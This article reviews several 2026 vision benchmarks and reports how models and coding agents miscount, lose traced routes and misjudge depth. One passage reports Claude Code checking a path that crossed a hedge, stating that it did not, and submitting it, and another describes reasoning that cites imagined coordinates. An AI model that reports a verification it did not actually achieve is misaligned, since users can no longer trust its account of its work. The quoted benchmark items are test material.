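With only 85 questions, GPT-5.5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, so the order of the models means little. On a single task, one answer changes a model's score by 20 points. The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance. The images are synthetic, but the high human scores suggest that the redrawn pictures still match the intended answers. The scores don't directly measure models released since July, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

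### Undercounting, losing the path and answering "same"

Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns in the wrong answers, pooling 18 runs of five models at various effort settings.

On the counting tasks, every model undercounted, and each missed a larger share of the items as their number grew. The team compares this to glimpsing the image instead of scanning it.

On three tracing tasks, the model had to list every stop along a route. Most lists went wrong within the first one or two stops, and no run produced a complete route, although the shortest had only six stops. A model that took each step correctly 90% of the time would complete about half of the six-step routes. The models seem to have lost the route almost immediately rather than drifting off it gradually, so a better memory for long routes would probably not have helped.

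On two comparison tasks, models had to name the parts that differed between two panels. They missed 73% to 100% of the differences, depending on the run, and wrongly flagged at most 21% of the identical parts. Reasoning can make a model more cautious without making it see better, as it did with GPT-5.5. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the differences and wrongly flagged 21% of the identical parts. At medium effort and above, it answered that there were no differences on nearly every question, so it missed all of them and flagged no identical parts.

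The team concludes that the models lack active observation, the ability to keep returning to an image to form and test hypotheses. The errors also fit a simpler explanation, that the visual tokens don't preserve exact positions and outlines well enough. A model with poor tokens would fail these tasks however often it returned to those tokens, so the benchmark results can't show which explanation is right.

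### Replacing looking with code

A model that can write code can use it to count or trace instead of doing so by eye. For example, it can separate an image into regions by color and have the software count them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each ran in an isolated environment that contained only the image and the question, where it could write programs, crop the image and inspect the results.

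| System | All 85 questions | 25 tracing questions | Minutes per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 9 | 1 | | |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 32 | 1 | 12.5 | $2.74 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 21 | 3 | 14.7 | $4.23 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 43 | 10 | 13.9 | $7.63 |

The agents scored 24.7% to 50.6% overall. They did best on the comparison tasks (43% to 66%), where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it matches each candidate. Tracing stayed hard for every agent except the one with Fable 5. No agent solved any of the five questions about tangled loops.

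One of Codex's errors shows how a correct method can give a wrong answer. The question was how many areas a network of beads and strands enclosed. For a connected network drawn without crossings, the answer follows from Euler's formula:

enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, which gives 10 areas. Codex's program separated the network from the background by color, but cracks in the cobblestones caused errors, and it found only 67 strands and 56 beads. The formula then gave 12, which Codex submitted.

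In another example, Claude Code's program misclassified a shadowed hedge in a maze as a corridor and drew a path through it. Claude Code inspected the drawing, wrote that the path never crossed a hedge, and submitted it. In a third example, a program following a strand jumped to another one at a crossing and stopped early, and the agent submitted the shortened route. A person would have seen each of these mistakes at a glance in the picture the agent had just made, but checking a tool's output requires the same skill that the tool was supposed to replace.

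The team selected the four published examples and doesn't report how often agents missed such errors. The agents averaged 34 to 53 tool calls per question and still submitted many wrong answers.

### How models can score 97% on one test and 11% on another

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) seems to contradict these results. It collects 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with images. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, without tools.

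Three older models took both tests at the same effort settings, so a direct comparison is possible. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | ActiveVision, July 2026 | Humanity's First Exam, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6 | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 93.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | 97.8 |
| People | 96.1 | 90.8 |

GPT-5.5 scored 74 points higher on *Humanity's First Exam* than on ActiveVision, so the difference is not mainly due to newer models. People did slightly worse on *Humanity's First Exam* and took longer, with a median of about a minute per question, so the ActiveVision questions are not harder for them. Part of the gap comes from the exam's 228 questions without images, which don't test vision.

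The rest probably comes from how many visual judgments each answer needs. Counting mugs takes a handful, while an ActiveVision question can take dozens, and the answer must match exactly. If a model makes each judgment correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. At 97% per judgment, it gets 4 in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. At 90%, the figures are 66% and 12%. So an error rate that barely lowers scores on short questions can make a model fail many of the long ones. This can't explain the tracing results, where the models failed at the first step or two. Those tasks seem to need something the models did very badly.

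The mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* point to the same weakness. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). These shares are approximate because a model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes, but a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, agreed on 84% of cases. Across all 18 models, about 9% of answers were wrong, so visual errors affected about 7% of all answers. Of the 303 cases of miscounting, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element, which is what an occasional slip among several judgments would produce.

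Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure. They wrote four versions of each question and counted a model as reliable on that group of four only if it answered all four versions correctly four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra was reliable on 92.4% of the groups and Fable 5.2 on 73.7%. On the groups that test vision, the figures were 90.2% and 62.4%.

Averaged over the 18 models, raising reasoning effort from low to the highest setting added 28.5 points to this score on questions with strict instructions, such as avoiding a certain word, but only 1.9 points on counting objects, the smallest gain of all 20 categories. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 57.2% to 98.3% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 83.7% to 90.2% on vision. This matches the small effect of reasoning on ActiveVision. A model can catch an arithmetic slip by rereading its own text, but rereading can't correct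 a miscount that is already in the text.

Newer models are still improving at vision. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on the strict vision measure and Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to be hard for models older than these two, although the answers of some models in the final test also influenced which questions they dropped. The newest models would probably score higher on ActiveVision than those tested in July.

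### Tracing has improved more than counting

HumanSightBench, dated November 13, 2026, shows where the improvement has been uneven. It has 2,876 short questions, each of which three annotators answered correctly before Su and colleagues included it. Each model had three attempts at each question, and the table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly at least once.

| Type of question | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
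|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10.7 | 27.5 | 22.9 |
| Line tracing | 28.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Contour recognition | 24.6 | 68.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 46.4 | 83.4 | 61.9 |
| All questions | 37.2 | 65.6 | 63.9 |

The score on line tracing rose from 7 to 21 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. That is unlikely to be luck, even though the category apparently has only 25 questions. Fine-grained discrimination, probably the closest category to comparing, also improved a great deal. Counting improved too, but GPT-6 Astra still failed almost three-quarters of the counting questions in all three attempts.

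GPT-6 Astra might still fail ActiveVision's tracing tasks despite scoring 84% on tracing, because it had three attempts and several ActiveVision tasks require the entire route in order. However, the team removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the counting score reflects performance on hard cases more than on ordinary ones.

In one of those hard cases, the models had to count the rings in a picture that have exactly the same color as a marked one. The correct answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts, and the other three models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. The models' reasoning went through the picture region by region and gave coordinates that Su and colleagues describe as imagined, which is a form of hallucinated grounding. For a crowded scene, such a list is not reliable evidence that the model counted the objects.

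### Which errors an agent can repair

Benchmarks from 2025 had already tested whether tools improve visual reasoning. VisualToolBench showed that cropping, zooming and resampling an image can help, and TIR-Bench also covered other kinds of image processing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors, which shows more precisely what the tools can and can't do.

A benchmark published in October 2026 has 522 questions on photographs and videos about what a scene implies, such as why a man stopped running after a bus. Reviewers discarded questions that could be answered from a sharp crop. People scored 93.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%.

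One question in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, a company that helped build the benchmark, requires tracing a path backward. The image is a painted landscape with a traveler and two dogs on a track, and the model must say which side of the frame the traveler entered from. The track leads back to the bottom edge, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the lower left in all three attempts. That answer is close to correct, and the models may have followed the track only roughly.

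The team then ran four models on 388 of the questions inside Claude Code or Codex. Claude Opus 5 improved the most, from 30.8% to 51.3%. GPT-6 Astra improved from 54.4% to 59.3% but searched far less, taking a median of 14 steps compared with 72 for Opus 5. The next table counts the main causes of error for the four models together. "Repaired" is the share of the original errors that became right answers in the agent runs.

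| Cause of the error | Single answer | Agent | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the decisive clue | 154 | 110 | 34% |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 | 35% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 | 39% |
| Misread which way something faces | 117 | 93 | 40% |
| Misread motion or the order of events | 83 | 52 | 33% |
| Took an overlap in the picture for real alignment | 102 | 101 | 24% |
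| Misjudged a line of sight | 22 | 27 | 9% |

An agent corrects errors when the clue is in the picture and a closer look makes it clearer. For example, Opus 5 had to say which team had won a rugby match in a 30-second clip. Without tools, it assumed that a kneeling player in white had lost, and chose the wrong team. As an agent, it enlarged the players and sampled the first seconds after the final whistle at up to eight frames a second, until it could tell that the white team was celebrating.

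Depth is different because a lamp behind a man's head and a lamp directly above it can occupy the same spot in a photograph, and enlarging that spot doesn't distinguish the two positions. The agents corrected about a quarter of the depth errors, but new ones appeared, so the total barely changed.

In one such case, the model had to say where a hanging lightbulb would land if it fell, relative to a bald man below it in the picture. Opus 5 without tools correctly answered "behind him" in all three attempts. As an agent, it cropped the bulb and the head, measured the brightness of individual rows of pixels to find the bulb's exact center, and drew a vertical line down the picture from there. The line passed through the man's head, so it answered that the bulb would land there. It had noted that the bulb might be hanging behind him, but ruled this out after misreading how the light fell on his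 face. Like Codex with the beads and strands, it made an exact calculation from something it had misread.

A model can also miss half of an event when it examines a video more closely. GPT-6 Astra was asked why a woman in a workshop takes objects from other workers. Without tools, it answered correctly that she inspects the objects and hands them back. As an agent, it sampled the right seconds at four frames a second and described her taking the objects, but left out that she returned them. It had settled on an explanation early and only reworded it afterward.

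The number of steps a model takes is a poor sign of how good its answers are. In Claude Code, Opus 5 took a median of 81 steps on questions it got wrong and 67 on those it got right, perhaps because hard questions take more steps. Models with similar scores can also differ widely in how many tool calls they make. As of November 6, 2026, on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 questions about scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 60% of the questions correctly in all three attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol answered 59%, but Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls.
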